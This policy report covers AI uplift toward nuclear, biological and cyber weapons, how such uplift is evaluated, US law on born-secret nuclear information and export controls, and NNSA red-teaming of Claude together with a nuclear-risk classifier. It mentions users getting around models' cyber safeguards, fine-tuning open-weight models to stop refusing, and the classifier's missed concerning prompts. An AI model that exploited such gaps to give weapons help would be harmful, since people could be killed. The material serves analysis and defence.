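# AI models and weapons knowledge: nuclear secrets, biological weapons, cyberattacks and when governments should step in

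## Weapons knowledge and how a model could add to it

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can explain technical subjects, write and run code, and guide a person through a long procedure. Most of this is ordinary help with science and engineering, but some of it overlaps with what a person would need to make a weapon or break into a computer network. AI companies and several governments now test models for such abilities. Policy writers usually group the physical weapons as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and discuss cyberattacks alongside them. Governments have to decide which abilities, at what level, would justify stepping in, and how to tell whether a model has them.

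The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, describes several companies that released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. The companies presented this as a precaution; the tests had not established that the models gave such help. By August 2026, multiple developers' evaluations no longer excluded a "high" risk of biological misuse, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Findings on cyberattacks go out of date even faster. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no fully autonomous attack in the real world. In July, Rescorla (2026) wrote in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that existing models could already mount sophisticated attacks.

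For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks. The experts ranked weapons and cyberattacks among the five most severe, with more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, even if society took pragmatic precautions. These estimates are judgments, and there is no series of past catastrophes to check them against.

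### Secret, scattered and tacit knowledge

"Weapons knowledge" covers at least three different things, and a model bears on each differently.

Governments keep some weapons knowledge secret. In the United States, secret information about nuclear weapons has its own legal category, Restricted Data. A model trained only on public text should not contain such secrets unless someone leaked them or the model can work them out from published science.

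Most weapons knowledge is public but scattered across papers, textbooks, manuals and forum posts. The work is in finding the right pieces, discarding the wrong ones and fitting the rest together. Language models are good at this, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that they let novices find relevant information and put it in context faster than internet searches alone.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and seldom write down. Scientists in *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of AI help with physical work, described judging problems at the bench by sight, touch and smell. One said AI could draft small pieces of an experiment plan but not plan a whole experiment, because that takes a detailed memory of how the stations in a particular laboratory connect.

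Researchers disagree about how firm a barrier tacit knowledge is. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, which suggests that some of the knowledge called tacit is merely unwritten, and that a model can supply it on request. But the test measured only answers, and someone at a bench still has to notice that a step has failed, describe the failure and carry out the fix. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports mixed evidence from laboratory tasks and cites other researchers' argument that the tacit barrier is overstated. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes helping a person write a plan from helping someone who has never worked in a biology laboratory do the work. Few public studies have measured the second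 kind of help.

### What stands in the way of each weapon

Zarka (2026) notes in *Revolution or Evolution* that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons have traditionally depended on physical materials, specialised facilities and human expertise. The balance between these differs a great deal from one type of weapon to another.

Nuclear material is the scarce ingredient in a nuclear weapon. *AI and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025), a paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), judges that a modern weapon is likely to be beyond a non-state group, but that such a group might build a crude device using public information. The group would still need nuclear material, most of which is kept behind armed guards and fortified barriers, and a clear explanation of the physics would not help it get past them. A state may be able to produce the material itself. *Artificial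 Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) credits past success in stopping the spread of these weapons to the difficulty of acquiring fissile material (the kind that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and the visibility of the large plants involved. It warns that models may soon replace some of the skilled people a state needs to design a bomb and hide the programme. This forecast concerns actors that can already obtain the material.

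Biological weapons depend more on skill than nuclear weapons do. The facilities can be much smaller, so a larger share of the difficulty lies in doing delicate work correctly, which is why the argument over tacit knowledge is mostly about biology. Materials still matter, though, and some of the experts whom Bengio and colleagues cite list equipment and regulated supplies, along with complex procedures, among the obstacles novices still face.

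A cyberattack needs little beyond knowledge, time and a computer. Attackers look for a target, find a weakness in its software, exploit it and then maintain their access. Models can help at several of these stages. A failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. Models can also help defenders find the same flaws, which the software's owner can then repair.

### Uplift and expected harm

Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of doing harm, compared with what they could do without it. As a number it is a subtraction:

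uplift = chance of success with the model − chance of success without it

Not everyone uses the word this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting definitions. RAND, a research organisation, has counted any gain in human performance, while OpenAI has used the term for the difference between one version of a model and the next. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also treats the term as the difference between having the model and not having it. This definition is useful because it forces the analyst to state what "without the model" means.

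Uplift alone does not give the damage. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, write the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as attempt rate × success rate × severity. Work that out once with the model and once without, keep attempts and severity the same, and the difference is:

expected added harm = number of attempts × uplift × harm per success

As an example with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people attempt some attack, and a model raises each person's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. That uplift of only 0.2 percentage points raises the expected number of successes from one to three. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises from about 63% to about 95%.

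Changing the number of attempts changes the answer as much as changing the model does. The figures below are again invented.

| Attempts | Success rate without the model | Success rate with it | Expected successes without | Expected successes with | Added successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.11% | 100 | 110 | 10 |

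In the last row, the model gives each attacker only a twentieth of the help it gives in the second row, but it adds five times as many successes. Each of those successes does less harm, though, since one biological attack could outweigh a very large number of computer intrusions.

A model may also change the number of attempts. *Dark Speculation* (2025) discusses the idea that few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one, so a model that gives the skill to people who want to use one creates new attackers. If attempts in the invented case double to 2,000 at the higher success rate, expected successes rise from one to six. Two of the five extra successes come from people who would have tried anyway. The simple formula leaves out the other three, which come from people the model drew in.

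*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) was an attempt to estimate such numbers for nine kinds of cyberattack. The researchers split risk into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage, and they separate "efficacy uplift" (attacks succeed more often) from "volume uplift" (there are more attacks). In their models, AI raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor explained most of the increase. The nine security experts they consulted on one scenario disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. The quantity that can change the result most is therefore also among the hardest to estimate, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now.

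How easily an attempt can be checked explains part of the gap between weapon types. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) point out in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that when answers are easy to check, it makes sense to run an AI system thousands of times even if each try has a tiny chance of working. Software often allows this, but experiments with physical materials use up time and supplies with every failure and may attract attention.

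### Four kinds of evidence

Evaluators can't run a real attack to see whether a model helps, so they use substitute tests. Companies rely on these tests to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which they have promised to act.

The easiest substitute to run is a benchmark, a fixed list of questions with known answers. Anyone can repeat it and compare models. The *Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy* benchmark asks about knowledge that is related to the dangerous material or underlies it, and leaves out whatever its makers thought too sensitive to publish. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, warns that higher accuracy on the chemistry part of this benchmark does not by itself demonstrate an operational weapons capability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) therefore uses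 such scores as a first screen to decide when fuller tests are worth running. Scores can also mislead because the questions leaked into the training data, or because every leading model now scores near the top. They also don't measure whether attackers would use a model. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that attackers adopt a tool for their own reasons, such as whether it saves them money.

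Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a system do what it should not, is more flexible. A biologist can follow up on a half-right answer and recognise a rare piece of good advice that a fixed list of questions would have missed. The results depend heavily on who is on the team, how long they have and what tools the model can use. Obtaining dangerous help proves that the model can provide it, but failing to obtain it is much weaker evidence that the model can't, since Bengio and colleagues note that flaws often escape testers with limited access or resources.

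Only trials with human participants measure how well people do both with a model and without it. Researchers assign people at random to one condition or the other and compare the results. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.3% would take roughly 7,800 people in each group, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Trials that large are hard to run, so researchers measure intermediate steps that people complete more often, and because of weapons treaties and secrecy laws they frequently use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. They must then infer from those results how much a model would help with an actual weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting these tests, notes that search engines now show AI answers to participants who are supposed to work without AI, and that participants can use commercial chatbots after hours. Both would make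 a model's effect look smaller than it is. The model may also be out of date by the time a good trial's results are published.

Evaluators can also give the model a task and some tools and have it work alone. For cyberattacks, this is close to realistic because simulated networks pose similar problems to real ones, although many tests check isolated skills or give the model source code that a real attacker would not have. For biology, it covers design and planning done on a computer but not laboratory work. The results depend on the scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and use tools, so a poor score may reflect poor scaffolding. The score can also understate what a person and a model could do together, because the model may fail at a step where a person could have quickly fixed the problem.

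None of the four includes a count of attempts. Evidence of attempts comes from incident reports and threat intelligence, from which analysts can seldom tell with confidence whether AI made the difference.

### Closed and open-weight models

After release, a developer can respond to a worrying result only if it still controls the model. A closed model runs on computers its provider controls, and users reach it through a chat window or a programming interface. Its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, stay secret. The provider can add safeguards: trained refusals, classifiers (separate programs that label a conversation as harmless or concerning) and account monitoring. Rescorla rates these safeguards as modestly effective.

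An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Outside researchers can study it closely, and a hospital or a small company can use it without sending private data elsewhere. But users can also train it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies. According to Rescorla, the best Chinese models, which include the leading open-weight ones, have historically been six months to a year behind the best closed models, though some mid-2026 releases are competitive on certain tasks. Judging by that record, safeguards on a closed model delay access to an ability until a model with a similar one can be downloaded.

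Open-weight models can also reduce the uplift attributed to a new model, because they count as part of what a person could do without it. The developer of Beam relied on this when it called its model's contribution to biological weapons capability immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline. Suppose a person succeeds 0.1% of the time with the internet alone, 0.28% with the best downloadable model and 0.3% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 0.02 percentage points against the downloadable model and 0.2 against the internet. Both figures are correct, but using only the smaller one is a problem because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, small increments add up. Ten releases that each added 0.02 points would triple the original success rate, even though no single developer would have made a difference that looked important.

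### The government bodies

Two public bodies specialise in testing AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British government's science and technology department, and provided the secretariat for the review by Bengio and colleagues.

Two older American agencies matter because of the secrets they hold. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, maintains the nuclear stockpile and oversees national laboratories including Los Alamos, where Generous and colleagues wrote their paper. Its specialists have access to Restricted Data, so they can judge whether a model's answer contains any. An outside tester could not do this without already knowing the secret. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications, known as signals intelligence,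 and protects classified systems, so its expertise is relevant to what a model could do to a computer network.

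## The 1979 hydrogen bomb article and secrets a model works out for itself

Under a doctrine lawyers call "born secret", Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever works it out. Most other classified information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. A student who derived a principle of weapon design from library books would have created a government secret, and might commit a crime by passing it on. A language model trained on much the same books could derive the same principle. How American law would treat the model's answer depends largely on a statute from 1954 and one court case from 1979.

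### How the Atomic Energy Act works

Scientists began keeping nuclear secrets before the government did. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed his colleagues to withhold fission results that might help Nazi Germany. Quist (2002), in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, recounts that American scientists withheld one measurement that mattered for reactor design. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to an alternative material that they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Congress put nuclear secrecy into law in 1946. According to Quist, that law and its successor are the only American statutes that set up a programme to restrict the spread of information.

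The successor, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, is still in force. It defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data the government has declassified or removed from the category. The born-secret doctrine comes from the word "all", because the definition isn't limited to the government's own data or to data from a secret source.

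A private person commits a crime by passing on Restricted Data only if they intend to injure the United States or secure an advantage to a foreign nation, or have "reason to believe" the data will be used to do either. The maximum penalty for acting with that intent is life in prison, according to the official text on GovInfo, the federal government's publishing site. FindLaw's *Communication of Restricted Data* gives the maximum for someone who only had reason to believe this as ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine.

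Present and former federal employees, contractors and licensees face a stricter rule. Under the provision on GovInfo that covers them, they commit an offence if they knowingly give Restricted Data to an unauthorised person and have reason to believe that it is Restricted Data. Several AI developers sell their models to federal agencies, so this offence might apply to them more easily than the general one.

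The government can also go to court before anyone has disclosed anything. If the responsible agency (originally the Atomic Energy Commission, now mainly the Department of Energy) judges that someone "is about to" violate the Act, the Attorney General may ask a court for an injunction, according to a section also published on GovInfo. Only the Attorney General can start a case, according to the copy of the Act that PolicyRisk publishes.

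The Act's list of things that may contain Restricted Data includes the word "model", between "plan" and "instrument". The drafters must have meant physical models, so the word is weak support for applying the Act to AI. But the list ends with "information", which is broad enough to cover AI.

### The case against *The Progressive*

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer on assignment for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, finished an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had relied on public sources and interviews with scientists and Department of Energy employees, according to *AI "Born Secret"?*, an analysis by Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson of what the case means for AI. The magazine sent the article to the department and asked it to check the technical accuracy.

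Officials replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data, and offered to help rewrite those passages. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, did not believe that a writer with Morland's limited background could have found so important a secret so easily. He and his colleagues refused the offer. The government sued on 8 March, and Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication the next day.

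Warren set out both sides' arguments in his opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). The magazine's lawyers argued that any diligent person could find the information and that other countries already had it or could get it. The government conceded that some of it was public, but argued that the danger lay in setting out "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported the government, stated that the public literature did not reveal the design concepts in the manuscript. An expert for the defence had used one of Bethe's published articles as a source.

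Warren sided with the government. The article contained ideas that he could not find in the public record. He added that even the public parts depended partly on Morland's skill at telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones, asking the right questions and making good guesses.

The judge did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide. A country would still need a large industrial base and many capable scientists to build the weapon. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized nation move faster by sparing it some dead ends. As an example of how long a dead end can last, he described French physicists in the late 1930s who overlooked an idea that now seems elementary. No other nuclear physicist noticed the oversight for about a year.

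A government order that stops someone from publishing is a prior restraint, which American courts presume violates the First Amendment. In 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren reasoned that the earlier case was different because the papers were historical, the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had forbidden their publication.

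Warren also compared the two mistakes he might make. If he wrongly stopped the article, he would infringe the freedom of the press, but someone could later correct the error. If he wrongly allowed it, the result could be nuclear annihilation. By this reasoning, even a minute probability of annihilation can seem to justify almost any restraint. Warren's estimate of the actual danger was much more modest. He thought some countries might get the bomb sooner.

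He suggested that the parties try mediation before he ruled. When that failed, he issued a preliminary injunction, a court order that holds until the full case is decided. To his knowledge, it was the first prior restraint of its kind in U.S. history.

No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning. While the case was on appeal, a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter about the bomb's development, and the government gave up the case (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October 1979 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November. *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* (Parker, 2009) describes Warren's opinion as a continuing precedent for judges who rule on classification. But a trial judge's preliminary ruling binds no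 other court, and Mark and Scher know of no other case that has squarely tested the born-secret doctrine.

### What people have worked out from public sources

In 1976, three years before Morland's article, a Princeton undergraduate named John Aristotle Phillips designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information alone. Zhang and Henderson report that the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. Phillips called himself a below-average physics student and concluded that if he could do it, "almost any intelligent person could". He wanted to show that the government needed to guard plutonium more closely.

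The weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, had already run a more controlled test. For its "Nth Country" experiment, which began in 1964, it recruited three physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive using only unclassified sources. By 1967 they had produced a design that the laboratory's specialists judged credible.

Both exercises were done only on paper, and neither dealt with the hydrogen bomb, Morland's subject. The Livermore physicists also had advanced training, salaries and some technical support. Even so, a competent physicist could get far on a bomb design using public sources decades before language models existed. A model that could do the same would give such a physicist little extra help with the design. Someone without the training might gain more but would still have no plutonium.

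### From a magazine article to a model's answer

Zhang and Henderson begin by comparing a model's answer to Morland's article. Suppose a model combines scattered public facts into unpublished instructions for a nuclear weapon. Under the government's 1979 theory, those instructions are Restricted Data, and giving them to a user counts as communicating them. Zhang and Henderson think there is a "high chance" of liability here. They add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, could subpoena a developer to evaluate a model's outputs.

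The comparison fits Warren's opinion well. He thought the article was dangerous partly because picking out and combining the right facts takes skill, and a capable model makes that skill available to anyone who can type a question. But Warren was ruling on one finished text that experts on both sides had read, whereas a model can produce a different answer each time, and some will be wrong. An inaccurate bomb design might still count as data "concerning" weapon design, since the definition doesn't require accuracy, but it would be much harder to show that the design could injure the United States.

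#### Who communicates the secret

A court could not imprison a model, so someone else would have to answer for the communication. Zhang and Henderson write at one point as though the model itself could be liable, but when they discuss the required state of mind, they examine what its creators knew. The developer of a closed model is the natural candidate for liability because it decides who gets access and which safeguards to apply, but it does not choose the particular answer and may never see it. The user asked for the answer but received the information rather than communicating it. Zhang and Henderson note that receiving Restricted Data can also be a crime if the recipient has the necessary state of mind.

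Open-weight models complicate this further. When a person runs a downloaded copy at home, the answer never leaves their computer. The developer communicated only by publishing the weights, perhaps a year earlier. To hold the developer responsible, the government would have to argue that the weights contained the secret.

#### A secret output and a secret model

Zhang and Henderson think this argument might succeed. They suggest that if published weights contain nuclear information that people can retrieve, the model may have been born secret when training encoded that information. Perhaps only the weights that encode it would be secret. If the developer can stop the model from revealing the information, as may be possible with filters on a closed model, then only the outputs might be secret.

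A developer can comply by blocking the output if only the output is secret. But if the model itself is secret, a developer that published the weights has already disclosed Restricted Data to everyone who downloaded them. Even copying the weights to a new server, or letting an engineer without a clearance work on them, might be a problem.

But the distinction fits poorly with the Act. A document locked in a safe is still classified, and by the same logic, if a model's weights contain Restricted Data, adding a filter should not change that. Filters do affect whether anyone communicates the data, which is a separate element of the crime. The better reading may be that open and closed models with the same knowledge have the same status, and that the developer of the open one has taken the further step of releasing it. On that reading, some closed models might contain Restricted Data that nobody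 has yet extracted, and their developers would be holding it without knowing.

It is also hard to say what it means for a model's weights to contain a fact. The model might have memorised a leaked passage, in which case the weights contain the secret in a fairly ordinary sense. Or it might have learned enough physics to derive the fact when someone asks. A physics textbook gives a good reader the same ability, and nobody classifies the textbook. Zhang and Henderson recognise this problem for AI systems that conduct research with tools, and ask at what point combining information makes it "born classified".

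#### What developers know

Conviction for the lesser offence requires "reason to believe" that someone will use the data to injure the United States or to benefit a foreign nation. Zhang and Henderson observe that Warren set a low bar for this. Once he was satisfied that the information could do harm, he largely assumed that the magazine had reason to believe so. They argue that a court could treat developers the same way, especially those that have publicly warned of the danger. Their example is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In October 2024 it wrote that about a year earlier it had warned of real CBRN risks from frontier models within two to three years. It added that it now thought the industry was substantially closer to those risks.

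If courts accepted this, a company could avoid giving prosecutors evidence by never studying the risks, so the law would discourage the testing that governments want. The editors of *The Progressive* also had far more specific notice than a general statement that future models may pose CBRN risks. Department of Energy officials had told them, by telephone and in person, that specific passages contained Restricted Data and that publishing those passages would help other nations. A developer that kept a model online after NNSA had told it about a particular dangerous answer would be in a position much closer to the magazine's.

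#### Whether the Act displaces state laws

Under field pre-emption, federal law can displace state law on a subject that Congress has taken over entirely. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have made developers liable for mass-casualty harms, including those from nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act may override provisions like this because the Act has no savings clause, which would preserve other laws.

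One section of the Act, available on GovInfo, is some evidence against Zhang and Henderson. It provides that the Act's offences "shall not exclude the applicable provisions of any other laws", and a state could argue that this is a savings clause. Opponents could reply that "other laws" means federal laws such as the Espionage Act, which Mark and Scher note prosecutors often use for nuclear leaks anyway. No court has settled the point for AI. Even if Zhang and Henderson are right, the Act could displace only the nuclear part of a state law, leaving its rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks in place.

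### How well the argument holds up

The doctrine's obscurity weakens it in practice. Mark and Scher say that one reason so few leaks go to trial is that prosecutors may have to reveal more secrets to prove the case. Prosecuting someone over a chatbot's answer would have the same drawback, because the government would be telling the world that the answer was worth suppressing. The threat of a lawsuit may therefore influence developers more than an actual lawsuit would.

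#### The First Amendment

Courts have not decided whether a model's answers count as speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person creates with a model as that person's speech, partly because the Supreme Court also protects people's right to receive information. They do not expect courts to give the model its own rights. They think weights will probably get less protection, since weights are instructions to a machine and people do not use them to exchange ideas. The closest precedent they find is a 1999 case about encryption software, in which a federal appeals court declined to treat machine-readable code as protected speech. That decision is not binding either. If Mark and Scher are right, the government could restrict the release of weights more easily than it could restrict what a chatbot tells its users.

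To justify an order like Warren's, the government must show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher doubt that speculative dangers from AI research would meet this standard, and they contrast them with nuclear weapons, whose destructive power is well documented. The government would therefore have a far stronger case for blocking a working bomb design than for blocking, say, a paper on training methods.

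Even then, a court would have to decide what to prohibit. The government asked *The Progressive* to delete only certain passages. A model has no passages to delete, so the nearest equivalent would be an order to block particular answers, but filters are unreliable. Withdrawing the whole model would stop millions of lawful conversations to prevent a few unlawful ones.

Mark and Scher think that a licensing system, in which developers need approval before release, would be more likely to survive in court. Judges treat licensing of speech as a prior restraint too, but they allow it if officials apply clear standards, decide promptly and bear the burden of justifying a refusal, and if a court can review their decisions. If approval depended on the subject matter of a model's answers, the government would probably also have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

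National security can be such an interest. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher argue that courts could uphold a rule against AI help with biological weapons on similar grounds. They believe Congress would have to pass a new law first, because existing agencies lack the authority.

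#### Secrets that many models can derive

Secrecy works best when few people hold a secret and all of them know they hold it. Neither condition would hold if a dozen models could derive the same fact. Each derivation would create Restricted Data, on computers in many countries, for users who would not know they had received it. Developers could not reliably search their models for it because the government does not publish a list of what to look for. American courts would have little power over a foreign company that released a similar model.

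Scientists made a version of this complaint soon after the 1946 Act. According to Cliffipedia's *Born secret*, researchers often could not tell what they were allowed to publish or even discuss. Critics urged the Atomic Energy Commission to issue detailed catalogues of the kinds of data that fell outside the category. This was a sensible idea, because such a list can identify what is safe without describing what is dangerous. Zhang and Henderson want something similar for AI, with clear thresholds and guidance on how to evaluate a model. They point out that a few large companies can consult officials privately, but smaller developers will need a formal process as their models improve.

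Warren accepted that other countries might eventually get the hydrogen bomb, but thought that delay could be valuable in itself. That is a fair argument for a restriction as long as it actually causes delay. His injunction held up Morland's article for about eight months, and became pointless once a newspaper published similar information. If several developers offer models with the same ability, restraining one of them would cause even less delay.

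Zhang and Henderson end by saying that if ordinary people have access to models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on "downstream interventions" and rely less on restricting information. For nuclear weapons, the obvious intervention is to guard the material needed to make them, which is what Phillips wanted in 1976.

The Act does not directly apply to other weapons. The Federation of American Scientists warned in its brief to Warren that recombinant DNA research might raise the same conflict between safety and publication. Congress has never created a born-secret category for biology. Quist mentions one voluntary substitute, a 2002 decision by the American Society for Microbiology to screen papers submitted to its journals for information that someone could misuse.

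### Who exports a model's answer

Export controls raise the same problem of who is communicating the information, and the US government has already used them against a model. They restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, and they treat releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

Just Security's 2025 article *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* discusses who counts as the exporter when someone in China gets controlled technical data from an American chatbot. The user is the recipient, so the article concludes that the exporter is the company that developed the model and gave the user access. Civil liability under export control rules does not depend on intent, so a company might be liable even if a user had tricked its model into answering. In this respect, the rules are harsher than the Atomic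 Energy Act.

The rules are more lenient in another respect, because they exempt information that is already public. *Just Security* doubts that the exemption would cover everything a model produces, because a model can combine public facts into something nobody has published, and answering one person is not publication. In 1979, the government made much the same argument about combining public facts.

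The problem has already appeared in testing by the Law Reform Institute, which asked models from four American developers plain questions about defence equipment. Every model gave information that was probably under export control in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted access to entire models, not just particular answers. It ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including the company's own employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order followed a report that users could get around the safeguards on the models' cyber abilities. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth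 of the order unprecedented.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the government might be controlling:

- **The weights.** They fit the law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect some employees and no ordinary users.
- **The answers.** Some of them may count as technology, if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item.
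- **Access to the running model.** This is the hardest to call an export, and it is what the order cut off.

The Commerce Department's past practice counts against its position on access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three of the department's advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user sees neither the weights nor the source code. The government might reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training another model on large numbers of its answers. The essay counters that people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software, yet the rules do not treat releasing such software to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

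An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department withdrew it after about three weeks, DW reported, before any court had ruled on whether access to a model is an export. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks in the models and to tell the government about malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement, according to a Reuters report in techpartner.news, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In November 2026 its export-control bureau issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips and servers (BIS, 2026). The rule deals with foreigners who rent computing power and does not settle who counts as the exporter of a model's answer.

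## Testing Claude for nuclear weapons secrets

Anthropic needed NNSA's specialists to check whether its Claude models give away nuclear secrets, because its own staff are not supposed to know them. In April 2024 the specialists began red-teaming one model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in a top secret environment. That November, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in such a setting before. By August 2025 the company and the agency had built a classifier to flag worrying nuclear conversations. The classifier's test scores are public, but the red-teaming results are not.

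### The secret tests

Anthropic used an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, to prepare Claude for government use. NNSA staff then looked for ways someone could misuse the model, for example to develop a weapon. The pilot programme was to run through February 2025, which gave them time to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well. Anthropic had already released that model in June 2024, so the tests did not decide whether it could go on the market.

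Anthropic told Axios that it would share what it had learned with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests, but it did not publish the findings. NNSA may have found that Claude had no dangerous knowledge, that it had some but refused to share it, or that it shared such knowledge freely. Each result would call for a different response, and outsiders can't tell which one NNSA got. The decision to build a classifier doesn't show which, since Anthropic and NNSA could have been preparing for more capable models.

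### A list of warning signs that NNSA could share

The simplest way to build a nuclear classifier would have been to use examples of secret information from the government and real conversations from Anthropic, but NNSA had to keep its information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic described this as the hardest part of the project. Even marking Claude's answers right or wrong could have revealed secrets by confirming a correct guess.

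After a year of red-teaming, NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators that distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it, and the team turned it into a classifier. Anthropic compares the classifier to an email spam filter.

NNSA and Anthropic had to test the classifier without using real conversations. Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate several hundred artificial ones, some concerning and some benign. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the labels it expected. Anthropic then made changes based on NNSA's comments, and they repeated the cycle.

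This method is limited because an indicator that is safe to share cannot describe the secret it helps to protect. The classifier can therefore detect that a user seems to be working on a weapon, but not whether Claude's answer is correct or contains Restricted Data. NNSA's specialists don't see users' conversations, so an innocent-looking question that drew out a "born secret" fact might go unnoticed.

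### What the scores mean

The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and labelled the other 5.2% benign. It flagged none of the benign prompts, and overall it labelled 96.2% of prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described the 5.2% as harmless conversations wrongly flagged, but was later corrected. The difference is important because a false alarm inconveniences a student or a reactor engineer, while missing a concerning prompt could help someone build a weapon.

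Anthropic took the absence of false alarms to suggest that the classifier would leave legitimate educational, medical and research discussions alone. The test was too small to support much confidence in this, and the published percentages show how few of its prompts were benign. Every error was a missed concerning prompt, so the 3.8% of all prompts that the classifier got wrong are the same prompts as the 5.2% of concerning ones that it missed:

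share of prompts that were concerning = 3.8% ÷ 5.2% ≈ 73%

Anthropic said only that the test used "hundreds" of prompts. If there were 300, about 80 were benign. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of benign conversations would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 80. Flagging none is good evidence against a false-alarm rate of 10%, but it can't distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.001%.

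The scores may also be too high because Anthropic improved the classifier over several rounds of testing. If the last round reused prompts from earlier ones, the classifier had in effect been tuned on some of the prompts used to score it.

### Real conversations

Anthropic then tested the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic. Real conversations were "more complex and surprising" than the artificial ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, people asked Claude about them, and the classifier wrongly flagged some of these conversations. A second system, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, reviewed groups of flagged conversations and correctly identified them as discussions of current events. Anthropic did not publish a false-alarm rate for real traffic.

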